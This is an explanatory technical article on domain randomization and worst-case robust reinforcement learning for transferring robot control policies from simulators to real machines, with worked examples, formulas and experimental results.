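# Domain randomization and worst-case robust reinforcement learning under model uncertainty

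## What is model uncertainty, and what does it do to a policy trained in a simulator?

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to raise that score. For robots and other machines, much of this training happens in a simulator, where falls cause no damage and thousands of simulated robots can run in parallel. But the controller must then work on a real machine whose mass, friction and delays nobody knows exactly. This uncertainty about which model of the system is correct is called model uncertainty. Domain randomization addresses it by training one controller on many plausible simulators to maximize its average score across them. Worst-case robust reinforcement learning instead maximizes the controller's lowest score across the plausible simulators.

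### The decision process and its parameters

Both approaches build on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a system controlled step by step. An MDP has states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information from the past that affects what happens next. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of a mobile robot approaching a docking station. The state is the robot's position error p and velocity v, and the action a is an acceleration command. Over each time interval h, the position changes by hv and the velocity by ha, plus Gaussian noise on both. The reward is −(q_p p² + q_v v² + r_a a²), which penalizes distance from the dock, speed and acceleration.

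A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. The discounted return of one run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. Since noise makes the same policy earn different returns on different runs, the usual measure of a policy π is its expected return:

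$$J(\pi,\xi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The symbol ξ denotes the simulator parameters, the physical quantities such as mass, friction or delay that determine how the simulated system behaves. Lee's docking robot could have a parameter for motor strength. A command a would then change the velocity by hξa, and a robot with ξ = 0.8 would get four fifths of the commanded push. Each value of ξ gives a different MDP, so *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the simulator as a family of MDPs.

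The nominal model is the simulator run at the single best guess of its parameters, written ξ̂. The uncertainty set is the set of models or parameter values the policy is meant to handle, often a region around ξ̂. Researchers choose very different widths for this set. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) varies the torso mass of one simulated humanoid, which has to stand up from the floor, from 0.1 to 16.0, a factor of 160. *GzDRL* (2026), which describes a reinforcement learning tool for the Gazebo robot simulator, varies mass, inertia and motor response times by 10% either way.

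A set can also consist of transition probabilities themselves rather than physical parameters. A common method estimates each probability from data and puts a confidence interval around it. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, object that this treats the probabilities as unrelated when they often share a cause. Suppose a robot's chance of slipping in every corridor depends on one friction coefficient. Separate intervals then allow models in which one corridor is slippery and the next is not, even though the floor is the same throughout. They map the statistical uncertainty back onto the shared parameters and get substantially tighter estimates from the same kind of data.

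### Wrong values, missing mechanisms and plain chance

A simulator's physics can be wrong in two ways. It may have the right parameter with the wrong value, such as a friction coefficient of 0.6 when the real floor's is 0.4. Or it may leave out an effect altogether. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) gives the example of a model that omits the twisting of a cable or the give in a soft gripper pad, which no value of ξ can correct. Simulators also rarely model the drop in battery voltage under load and with age, which lowers the torque the motors can deliver (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*).

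In practice the two kinds of error are easy to confuse, because a wrong parameter value can compensate for a missing mechanism. For example, an engineer could imitate a sagging battery by lowering the simulated motor strength. The simulator would then match the recordings made at one load but be wrong at another. To tell the two errors apart, *Physical AI* recommends comparing the simulator with the machine at speeds, loads and contact points outside the data used for fitting.

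Domain randomization and worst-case training over ξ both cover only models that the simulator can express. If the simulator doesn't include the battery, training for average or worst-case performance over a thousand masses never exposes the policy to a sagging battery. The policy may still cope if the margin it keeps against heavy loads also covers weak motors, but that would be due to luck or good engineering judgement about which parameters to vary, and the training objective doesn't ensure it.

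Ordinary randomness is different from model uncertainty. Lee's docking robot has Gaussian noise in its motion even when every parameter is right. *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020) distinguishes three sources of uncertainty by whether and how they can be reduced. More data reduces uncertainty about parameter values but not the randomness intrinsic to the environment, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. The third source, which the paper calls model inadequacy, is a class of models that cannot express the truth, and it calls for a better class. Uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge is called epistemic. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) argue in *Decision-making under uncertainty* that a plain MDP captures aleatoric uncertainty well but does not account robustly for epistemic uncertainty.

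Uncertainty about a parameter should be kept separate from the randomness of each transition because the parameter stays fixed throughout a trajectory. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes the process in two stages: draw the parameters first, then follow a whole trajectory in the resulting MDP. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy model in which a system earns 1 per step while it is running and continues to the next step with probability X, where X is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If X is drawn once and kept, the return for a given X is 1/(1 − γX), which averages about 2.56 at γ = 0.9. If X is redrawn at every step, the chance of continuing is effectively one half each time, and the average return is 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.82.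 The distribution of X is the same in both cases, but the averages differ because a fixed X makes the system equally durable or fragile at every step.

### What a mismatch does to the policy

Training a policy on one model tunes it to that model, including its errors. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score very well in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies and simulator-specific corner cases." For example, if a simulated foot grips slightly too well, training can favor a gait that relies on the extra grip. A modeling error can therefore do more damage than its size suggests, because optimizing for return steers the policy toward situations where the model overestimates it. Operations researchers encountered the same problem earlier in planning. *Robust Remanufacturing Planning with Parameter Uncertainty* (2021) notes, citing work from 2005 onwards, that optimal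 policies are quite sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two quantities that people often confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. The performance gap is the difference in one policy's return between them, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. Below, "sim-to-real gap" means the difference in how the policy behaves, so it is closer to the performance gap than to the reality gap. A large reality gap can be harmless if the policy does not depend on the parts that are wrong, which is why robust training is worth attempting. The survey also states the aim of transfer as minimizing the performance gap, but this is incomplete. A robot that never moves gets the same return in the simulator and on the factory floor, so it has no performance gap even though it is useless. The objective therefore also has to include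 the return on the real system.

*Physical AI* reports an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2025) that compared training on a single model with training on a set of variations. The test was zero-shot transfer, in which the policy gets no further training on the real system. Policies trained on one faithful digital copy of a real scene succeeded 25% of the time in that scene, while policies trained on a set of looser variations of it succeeded 90% of the time. The variations changed objects and layouts, not masses and friction, so the result is only indirect evidence about physical parameters.

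*GzDRL* varies physical parameters, but only in simulation, on the task of balancing an inverted pendulum on a flying quadrotor. One policy trained with fixed parameters and the other with new parameters every 10 episodes, and both were then tested on 1,000 episodes with randomized parameters. The fixed-parameter policy averaged a reward of 439.89 and the randomized one 642.97, about 46% more. The fixed-parameter policy had averaged 427.98 during its own training, so its score did not fall when the parameters varied, and the gap is not clear evidence of harm from a mismatched model. The experiment shows a benefit from varied training on one task with narrow parameter ranges, and part of that benefit may simply be better learning.

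### Three objectives

A designer who accepts that ξ is uncertain has to decide what the policy should maximize. Three answers anchor the field:

| Objective | Formula | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal return | $\max_\pi J(\pi,\hat\xi)$ | a point: the best guess ξ̂ |
| Average return (domain randomization) | $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}[J(\pi,\xi)]$ | a distribution p over parameters |
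| Worst-case return | $\max_\pi \min_{\xi\in U} J(\pi,\xi)$ | an uncertainty set U |

If the distribution puts all its weight on ξ̂, or the set contains only ξ̂, the three coincide. Otherwise they use different information. Benyamine and colleagues express them in one formula by treating the unknown model as a random draw, which makes the expected return random too, and then taking either its mean or its lowest possible value. The mean depends on every probability in the distribution. The lowest value depends only on which models are possible, so making a bad model ten times rarer doesn't change the worst case, but ruling it out can. This may appeal to a designer who cannot defend any particular probabilities. However, the policy can then be determined by the edge of the set, which is often the part with the weakest evidence behind it.

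All three formulas contain J, which averages over ordinary randomness. The worst-case return is therefore the lowest *expected* return over the models in the set, and a single run can still fall below it.

An invented example shows how far apart the objectives can land. A company wants one delivery robot policy for many buildings. Nine in ten have normal floors and one in ten has icy ones, and the robot cannot tell which it is on. Three policies are available, with these expected returns:

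| Policy | Normal floor (probability 0.9) | Icy floor (probability 0.1) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | −50 | 85 | −50 |
| Medium | 80 | 40 | 76 | 40 |
| Slow | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

With the normal floor as the nominal model, Fast scores higher than Slow under the nominal objective. Fast also has the higher average, 85 against 76, even though the average includes icy floors. Fast loses 150 points on ice, but only one floor in ten is icy, so the loss lowers its average by 15 points, and its higher scores on the other floors more than make up for that. Slow has the better worst case, 45 against 40.

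Both choices look a little odd. The worst-case objective selects Slow, which would maximize the average return only if the probability of ice were at least 87.5%. Compared with Medium, Slow gives up 35 points on normal floors to gain 5 on icy ones. Maximizing the average selects Fast until the probability of ice exceeds 18%, but no single building gets the average return. A company with a thousand buildings can count on an average of 85 per robot, while a customer with one building gets either 100 or −50 every day, because the floor does not change overnight. Medium comes second on both criteria and is probably what most people would buy. Neither objective selects it, but conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of models, does for a wide range of α.

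### Return and safety as separate quantities

None of these numbers measures whether the robot hit anyone. A designer can subtract points for collisions, but then the return combines speed and collisions in one number. Suppose deliveries earn 100 in total and each collision subtracts 10. A return of 80 may come from a fast run with two collisions or from a slower run with none. Lee advises robotics engineers to track constraint violations and individual reward components alongside total return, partly because a badly scaled reward term can produce high returns without success at the task.

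The constrained MDP builds this separation into the problem. Beside the reward it has a cost c for each step, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the expected total cost must stay within a budget d:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi,\xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi,\xi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Without discounting, a budget of 0.5 would allow an average of one collision every two fixed-length runs. A policy that exceeds the budget is inadmissible, however high its return. The budget, like J, concerns an expected value, so a single run may exceed it.

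Model uncertainty affects the cost C as well as the return J, and the worst parameter values for one may not be the worst for the other. A sticky floor that stalls the delivery robot severely reduces its return but causes no collisions. If the floor is slightly slippery, the return might stay high while the robot clips the shelving at every corner. Training against the worst return therefore doesn't limit the cost, and a policy that stays within its cost budget in the simulator can still exceed it on the real system.

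## How does domain randomization train a policy?

The average return over all plausible simulators is usually impossible to calculate exactly, but a program can estimate it by drawing simulators at random and averaging the returns. Domain randomization trains a policy to maximize this estimate. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, had an early success with the method in computer vision. They trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. They reasoned that with enough variety in the simulator, the network may handle the real world as one more variation. When the simulator's physics is randomized, the hope is similarly that a policy that works across a thousand simulated frictions will also work on the real floor.

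### The training loop

The procedure is simple:

1. The designer chooses which simulator parameters to vary and a distribution p(ξ) over their values, usually a range for each.
2. At the start of an episode (one run of the task), the program draws ξ from p. The parameters then stay fixed until the episode ends.
3. The current policy controls the simulated robot while the program records states, actions and rewards. Many simulators, each with its own ξ, do this in parallel.
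4. A reinforcement learning algorithm pools the recordings from all the simulators and adjusts one policy, making actions that led to high returns more likely.
5. The program goes back to step 2 with the updated policy.

*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues, 2026) used this loop to train a two-wheeled robot to ride mountain-bike trails. The team ran 4,096 simulators in parallel on one graphics card. Each round of training collected 24 steps from every simulator, about 98,000 in total. At the robot's 50 decisions per second, 16,000 rounds add up to roughly a year of riding.

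Averaging over the pooled episodes gives an estimate of the average objective. Suppose a round contains N episodes with independent draws ξ₁, …, ξ_N, and let G_i be the discounted return of episode i. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

Each G_i depends on both the random draw of ξ_i and the randomness within the episode, and the expectation averages over both. *Distilled Domain Randomization* (2021) identifies the outer expectation over ξ as the key difference from the standard single-MDP problem.

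To improve the policy, the algorithm also needs a gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's weights θ. The basic estimate is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi_\theta,\xi)\big]\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)$$

The formula uses only the returns and the policy's own action probabilities. The parameters ξ affect which trajectories occur but don't appear on the right-hand side, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms work on the pooled data without modification.

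For a fixed number of episodes, drawing a new ξ for each one minimizes the variance of the estimated return. With n draws of ξ and m episodes per draw, this variance is σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm), where σ_b² is the variance of J between simulators and σ_w² is the average variance within one. When nm is fixed, the second term is constant and the first is smallest at m = 1. Jenelten and colleagues instead draw mass and ground friction once per simulator, at startup. They use 4,096 simulators, so the first term is already small and reusing the draws probably adds little variance.

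Random draws rarely produce bad combinations of parameters. If two parameters are drawn independently and uniformly, and a tenth of each one's range is dangerous, both will take dangerous values in one episode in a hundred. With four parameters, all four will do so in one episode in ten thousand, so a batch of 4,096 simulators will usually contain no such case.

### Policies with memory

In an MDP with known parameters, a policy gains nothing from remembering the past, but when ξ is unknown, it can use past motion to estimate ξ. For Lee's docking robot, dividing an observed change in velocity by ha gives the motor strength ξ plus some noise, and averaging over many steps gives a good estimate. A memoryless policy receives only the current position and velocity, so it can't distinguish a weak motor from a strong one. It must start braking at the same distance with both, which is too early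 for one or too late for the other.

A history-dependent policy acts on past observations and actions as well. In principle it could update the probability of each ξ by Bayes' rule after every step:

$$p(\xi\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t)\;\propto\;p(\xi)\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}P_\xi(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k)$$

The policy would then choose actions that suit the values of ξ that remain likely. Engineers rarely program the update to these likely values. They typically use a recurrent neural network, which carries memory from one step to the next and learns during training to keep information that helps increase the return.

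The delivery-robot example assumed that the robot could not tell an icy floor from a normal one. Suppose it can brake once at the start, measure how far it slides, and then follow Fast on normal floors and Slow on ice. If the test lowers its score by 2 points, the robot scores 98 on normal floors and 43 on icy ones. Its average is 92.5, compared with 85 for Fast, and its worst case is only 2 points below Slow's. So most of the conflict between the average and the worst case in that example came from not knowing which floor the robot was on. Memory is less useful if the test is dangerous, such as braking at the top of a staircase.

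In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues compared policies with and without memory on a real robot arm. In each trial, the arm had to push a puck to within 7 cm of a random target on a table. They randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm link (from a quarter of its default to four times), the damping of each joint (from a fifth to twenty times) and the puck's friction (from 0.1 to 5). They did little calibration, and the real and simulated arms moved quite differently when given the same target trajectory.

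Peng and colleagues also trained a second network, called a critic, which predicts returns and is used only during training. They gave the true parameters to the critic but not to the policy, because the parameters are known in simulation but not on the real arm. They trained each policy on about 100 million steps, which took around 8 hours on a 100-core cluster.

| Policy | Success in randomized simulators | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
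|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized, recurrent memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomized, sees the last 8 states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomized, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomized, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Comparing the two memoryless policies isolates the effect of randomization. The policy trained with randomization succeeded in 8 of 12 trials, and the one trained without it failed in all 10, a clear difference even with so few trials. The evidence that memory helps is weaker. The recurrent policy succeeded in 25 of 28 real trials, but its advantage over the memoryless policy's 8 in 12 could be due to chance, although it also learned faster in simulation. When Peng and colleagues attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid, the recurrent policy succeeded 91% of the time.

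They then retrained the recurrent policy with one source of variation removed at a time. Success on the real arm fell from 89% to 64% with fixed link masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed interval between actions, and 25% without sensor noise. The action interval and sensor noise vary from step to step in their simulator, so a good part of the benefit in this experiment came from randomness within an episode rather than uncertainty about fixed physical quantities.

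### What theory guarantees

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) bounds how much return a randomized policy can lose on the real system. The simulator is a set of M decision processes, one of which matches the real system, but which one is unknown. Each training episode uses one of the M, chosen uniformly at random. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the history-dependent policy with the highest average return across the M processes. They define the sim-to-real gap as the return of the best policy for the real system minus the trained policy's return, both measured on the real system over H steps. The gap is therefore not the drop in one policy's return between simulator and real system. Its largest possible value is H, or one point per step.

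Their first bound needs two assumptions. In each system, some policy must be able to get from any state to any other within D steps on average. And any two systems must differ noticeably somewhere, meaning that for at least one state and action their next-state probabilities differ by a total of at least δ. With S states, the shortfall is then at most on the order of

$$\frac{D\,M^3\log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}$$

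As the run gets longer, this grows only like log³ H. If some systems are nearly identical, so that the second assumption fails, the bound becomes

$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$$

Ignoring the logarithm, a run 100 times as long has ten times the total loss and a tenth of the loss per step. Chen and colleagues also prove that every policy has a total loss on the order of √(DMH) on some sets of systems, so no method can improve on the √H growth in general.

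The proof starts with a policy whose return falls short of the optimum by at most C on each of the M systems. The policy trained by domain randomization has the highest average return, so its average shortfall is also at most C, and its M shortfalls add up to at most MC. None of them is negative, so the shortfall on the real system is at most MC. Chen and colleagues then construct a policy with a small C. When the systems differ clearly, this policy visits the states where they differ, rules out the systems that don't fit what it observes, and then acts optimally for the one that is left. Otherwise, they use a learning algorithm whose losses grow with √H. The factor M comes from training on an average, since a policy can do badly on one of the M systems and still average well.

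These bounds require a policy with memory. For example, suppose a cart on a circular track earns a point for every clockwise step, and its motor may be wired forwards or backwards. A policy with memory can try one command, observe which way the cart moves, and lose at most one point. Any memoryless policy can't use the result of the trial, so it loses roughly half the available points or more under one of the two wirings, however long the run.

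The assumption that the robot can always get back to any state is harder to accept for real machines. It rules out broken axles and falls from which the robot cannot get up. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption, the shortfall can grow in proportion to H, so the guarantee is lost in the cases that matter most for safety. The guarantee also requires that the simulator can represent the real system, which excludes the missing mechanisms described earlier. Xu and Tran (2026) point out in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* that the bounds they know of all assume a finite set of actions, whereas most robot commands, such as a motor voltage, vary continuously.

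When parameter ranges are continuous, a random draw practically never matches the real parameters exactly. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the policy's return changes smoothly near the real system. The main term of their bound is then divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real one. If "close" means that each of ten parameters must land in the right fifth of its range, that probability is about one in ten million, and the bound is useless at any realistic run length. Peng and colleagues randomized 95 parameters and succeeded anyway, presumably because the policy didn't need a close match on most of them. The theory explains why memory and randomization work well together, but engineers can't use it to decide how wide to make the ranges.

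### Choosing the ranges

Most designers use judgement to choose a range around each parameter's default value. The shape of the distribution matters too. If a mass can be anywhere from a quarter to four times its default, a uniform draw exceeds the default 80% of the time. Peng and colleagues drew masses, damping, friction and controller gains on a logarithmic scale, which for this range puts half the draws on each side of the default.

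Software defaults can distort the distribution without anyone noticing. Jenelten and colleagues found that their simulation toolkit drew static and dynamic friction independently between 0.5 and 1.2, then lowered the dynamic value to match the static one whenever it was higher, because dynamic friction can't physically exceed static friction. This happened in half of all draws, leaving those surfaces with exactly equal coefficients. They fixed this by drawing the dynamic coefficient first, then the static one from the values above it.

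Their account also shows how much work it can take to set ranges by hand. They randomized far fewer parameters than an earlier project on the same robot but gave them wider ranges, since this was easier to tune. Randomizing the motor controllers' gains had no clear benefit, so they left it out. They adjusted the randomization and the indoor test track over several months in response to failures on the real robot, including burst tires, broken rims and broken carbon frames. The policy never trained on real data, so this still counts as zero-shot transfer, although the ranges reflect what the engineers learned from the real robot.

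Xu and Tran made the process more systematic for a cart-pole, a cart on a track that has to swing up a hinged pole and balance it. They used a sensitivity analysis to choose which parameters to randomize, drew values uniformly from ranges around the nominal ones, and widened those ranges at a constant rate over a set number of episodes. Starting with narrow ranges makes early training more stable.

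In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) widened the parameter ranges according to the policy's progress rather than on a fixed schedule, a method they named automatic domain randomization. *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity* (2022), which applies the method to robotic grasping, describes the rule. Each range begins as a single value. During training, the program also tests the policy with parameters set to the edges of their current ranges. When the policy performs well at an edge, the program moves that edge outward by a preset step. For example, friction might start at 0.60 with a step of 0.05. Once the policy performs well there, the range becomes 0.60 to 0.65, and the next test of the upper edge is at 0.65.

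Akkaya and colleagues trained a policy this way, entirely in simulation, and it solved a Rubik's Cube with a real five-fingered robot hand. They report that automatic domain randomization greatly improved transfer for both the control policy and the vision system that tracked the cube. Policies with memory also showed clear signs of adapting to the hand while they ran, which fits the explanation of memory above. The method replaces hand-tuned ranges with a starting value, a step size and a standard for passing the test. However, the resulting ranges reflect the values the policy can handle in the simulator, which can differ a lot from the values that are plausible on the real machine.

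*Active Domain Randomization* (2019) changes how often each parameter value comes up within given ranges. It compares the policy's runs in randomized simulators with its runs in a reference simulator. A learned sampler uses the differences to find informative values and draws them more often, so training spends less time on variations that barely change the robot's behavior. This also changes the objective, because the policy maximizes its average return under the sampler's distribution q instead of the designer's p. To recover the average under p, the program would have to weight each episode by p(ξ)/q(ξ).

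All of these methods still require judgement, because ranges that are too wide can lower the return. An engineer who has recordings from the real machine can instead fit the ranges to those recordings.

### Recent results on real machines

Jenelten and colleagues trained one bicycle policy with randomization and sensor noise and another with neither. They then tested both in simulation with all randomization turned off, using 4,000 simulated robots at each of five difficulty levels. The randomized policy survived 94% of runs at the easiest level and 78% at the hardest, while the other survived 95% and 88%. Although the policy trained without randomization did better at both levels in simulation, policies trained without it vibrated strongly and fell immediately on the real robot.

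The comparison removed sensor noise together with the parameter variation, so the loss of either could explain the falls, and Peng and colleagues had already found that sensor noise matters a great deal. The simulation results also come from a single random seed. Still, the result shows that a test at nominal parameters can rank policies in the wrong order. Testing in randomized simulators is more informative, but it can also overestimate performance on the real robot. The unrandomized policy for the puck task succeeded 51% of the time in randomized simulators and never on the real arm.

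Randomization did not completely close the gap between simulation and reality for the bicycle robot. On an indoor course with a slalom, a ramp, a jump and a staircase landing, one policy succeeded in 99% of simulated runs and in 8 of 10 real ones. On a flat indoor circuit, another completed 130 consecutive laps at 6.85 seconds per lap, compared with 6.1 in simulation. Outdoors, the robot covered a kilometer-long trail in six separate stretches, which Jenelten and colleagues selected from 79 runs with a median length of about 74 m. Of the 67 failures they analyzed, 20 began with a wheel slipping on dry gravel, even though they had randomized friction using cautious ranges. Another 14 were collisions with roots, thin trunks and other obstacles too narrow to appear in the robot's terrain map, a problem that varying physical parameters does not address.

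Their policy also has no recurrent memory. Its inputs are the current sensor readings, a map of the terrain ahead and its own last action, so it cannot respond to an earlier slip by riding more carefully on the next patch of gravel. Whether memory would have prevented any of the falls is an open question. The robot does show that a nearly memoryless policy can transfer to difficult hardware, here with masses varied by only 10% either way.

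Some tasks need no randomization. Xu and Tran trained their balancing controller on one accurate model of the cart-pole, and on the real device it recovered from taps that tilted the pole by up to about 14 degrees. When they trained the swing-up controller in a similar way, it succeeded in simulation but broke a plastic wheel on the real cart within about 2 seconds. Its commands had jumped between −10 and +10 volts in less than a twentieth of a second. Their later version used randomization with gradually widening ranges and a filter that smooths the voltage, and it swung the pole up in all their experiments. They credit the filter with protecting the hardware, so the improvement was only partly due to randomization.

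The powertrain project mentioned earlier, *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, relies less on the learned policy. A conventional controller designed for the nominal model supplies the main command, and a policy trained with domain randomization adds a correction of limited size. The policy has less to learn, so a small network is enough. It ran on an embedded processor and controlled a real test bench without further tuning, despite the play between gear teeth that makes such systems hard to model. The limit on the correction also allows a stability analysis that doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

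## How do worst-case robust methods train a policy?

Domain randomization trains the policy on a bad combination of parameters only when random sampling produces one. Worst-case methods search for such combinations and train the policy on them. Their theory comes from operations research, where the problems were small enough to list every state in a table. The deep-learning versions still treat training as a game between the policy and an opponent that chooses the model, but most of the theory's guarantees no longer apply to them.

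### The robust MDP and its Bellman update

Iyengar (2002; journal version 2005), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*, independently developed the theory of robust Markov decision processes (MDPs). Both wanted policies that are less sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities. A robust MDP replaces the single distribution over next states for each state s and action a with a set of distributions, P(s, a). The goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return over all the models that these sets allow.

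*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, describes worst-case training as a game. The agent picks actions to maximize the return, and an opponent called nature picks transition probabilities to minimize it. Nature is only a device for finding the minimum return, so using it doesn't require believing that the real environment is hostile.

The standard way to solve an ordinary MDP is dynamic programming. It assigns each state a value V(s), the highest expected return obtainable from there on. To update V(s), the program takes each action in turn and adds its immediate reward to the discounted average value of the next states. The highest total becomes the new V(s). This is the Bellman update, and the robust version inserts a minimum over nature's options:

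$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads either to a state worth 10 or to a state worth 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The best estimate for the probability of reaching the good state is 0.9, but anything from 0.7 to 0.95 is possible. The nominal value of the action is

$$1+0.9\,(0.9\times 10+0.1\times 0)=9.1$$

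Nature picks the bottom of the range, so the robust value is

$$1+0.9\,(0.7\times 10+0.3\times 0)=7.3$$

If a second action also earns 1 but leads with certainty to a state worth 8, its value is 8.2 under both the nominal and the robust calculation. A nominal planner takes the risky action and a robust planner takes the safe one. The robust planner switches to the risky action only when the bottom of the range rises above 0.8, and the best estimate and the top of the range don't affect its choice.

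Robust value iteration starts with arbitrary values and repeatedly sweeps through the states, applying this update to each one. Iyengar proved that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, just as in ordinary value iteration. At γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps reduce the error to less than 1% of its initial size. He also proved that the resulting policy needs neither randomness nor memory, since it can pick one fixed action in each state without lowering its worst-case return.

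### Where the sets come from, and what they cost

Iyengar wanted sets with a statistical justification, so he built them from confidence regions. If the program has seen n transitions from a state-action pair and the observed frequencies are p̂, the set contains every distribution p that satisfies

$$D(p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}\;\le\;\frac{F^{-1}(\omega)}{2n}$$

D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far p is from p̂. F is the cumulative distribution function of a chi-squared variable whose degrees of freedom are one less than the number of states, and ω is the desired confidence level. For large n, the set contains the true distribution with probability about ω.

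In the example with two possible next states, an observed frequency of 0.9 over 100 observations gives a 95% range of about 0.84 to 0.95 and a robust value of about 8.5. With 10,000 observations, the range narrows to 0.894 to 0.906 and the robust value rises to 9.05, almost the nominal 9.1. More data therefore makes the policy less cautious without further tuning.

The 95% applies to each state-action pair separately, though. If a problem has 100 pairs and their estimates are independent, the chance that all 100 ranges contain the true values is only 0.6%. A designer who wants 95% confidence in the policy's worst-case return needs much wider ranges for each pair, or an argument that a few misses don't matter.

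The inner minimum looks expensive, because nature has infinitely many distributions to choose from. For relative-entropy sets it reduces to a search over a single number β. If v(s′) is the reward plus discounted value of next state s′, and t is the limit on the relative entropy, then

$$\min_{D(p\|\hat p)\le t}\mathbb{E}_p[v]=\max_{\beta>0}\Big\{-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-v/\beta}\big]-\beta t\Big\}$$

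The exponential gives low values of v extra weight, and a smaller β makes that weighting more extreme.

Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, concluded that robustness requires practically no extra computation. That is true of how the worst-case running time grows, but robust value iteration was slower in Iyengar's tests. It took around 8.8 seconds with 500 states, compared with 4.7 for ordinary value iteration, and 650 seconds with 2,000 states, compared with 136. He had not optimized the code and called the results preliminary.

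Iyengar also tested how much return the robust policy gives up, using random problems in which the planner must decide when to stop a process and collect a reward. At 95% confidence, the robust policy gave up about 15% of the nominal return, but its worst-case return was more than 2.5 times that of the nominal policy. He suggests that the two policies differed in only a few critical states, which would explain why the loss was so small.

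### Rectangularity

The robust update takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This is correct only if the distribution chosen for one state-action pair doesn't restrict the choices for other pairs, a property called rectangularity. A set of models is (s, a)-rectangular if it is the Cartesian product of the sets P(s, a), so that picking any allowed distribution for each pair gives an allowed model. A set is s-rectangular if choices are independent between states but may be linked between actions in the same state.

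Suilen and colleagues illustrate the definitions with three uncertain probabilities. Two belong to actions a and b in one state, and the third belongs to another state. If each can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9 regardless of the others, the set is (s, a)-rectangular. If the probability for b must be twice the one for a, the set is only s-rectangular. If the probability in the other state must also equal the one for a, the set is not rectangular.

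Rectangularity makes dynamic programming work because it lets the minimum move inside the sum. Take two steps, with distributions p₀ and p₁ and rewards r₀ and r₁:

$$\min_{p_0,\,p_1}\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[r_0+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{p_1}[r_1]\big]=\min_{p_0}\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\Big[r_0+\gamma\min_{p_1}\mathbb{E}_{p_1}[r_1]\Big]$$

To compute the right side, the program can first find the worst p₁, store the result as the value of the next state, and then find the worst p₀ using only that stored number. If p₀ and p₁ depend on a common cause, the worst p₀ and the worst p₁ may not be able to occur together, in which case the right side is too low.

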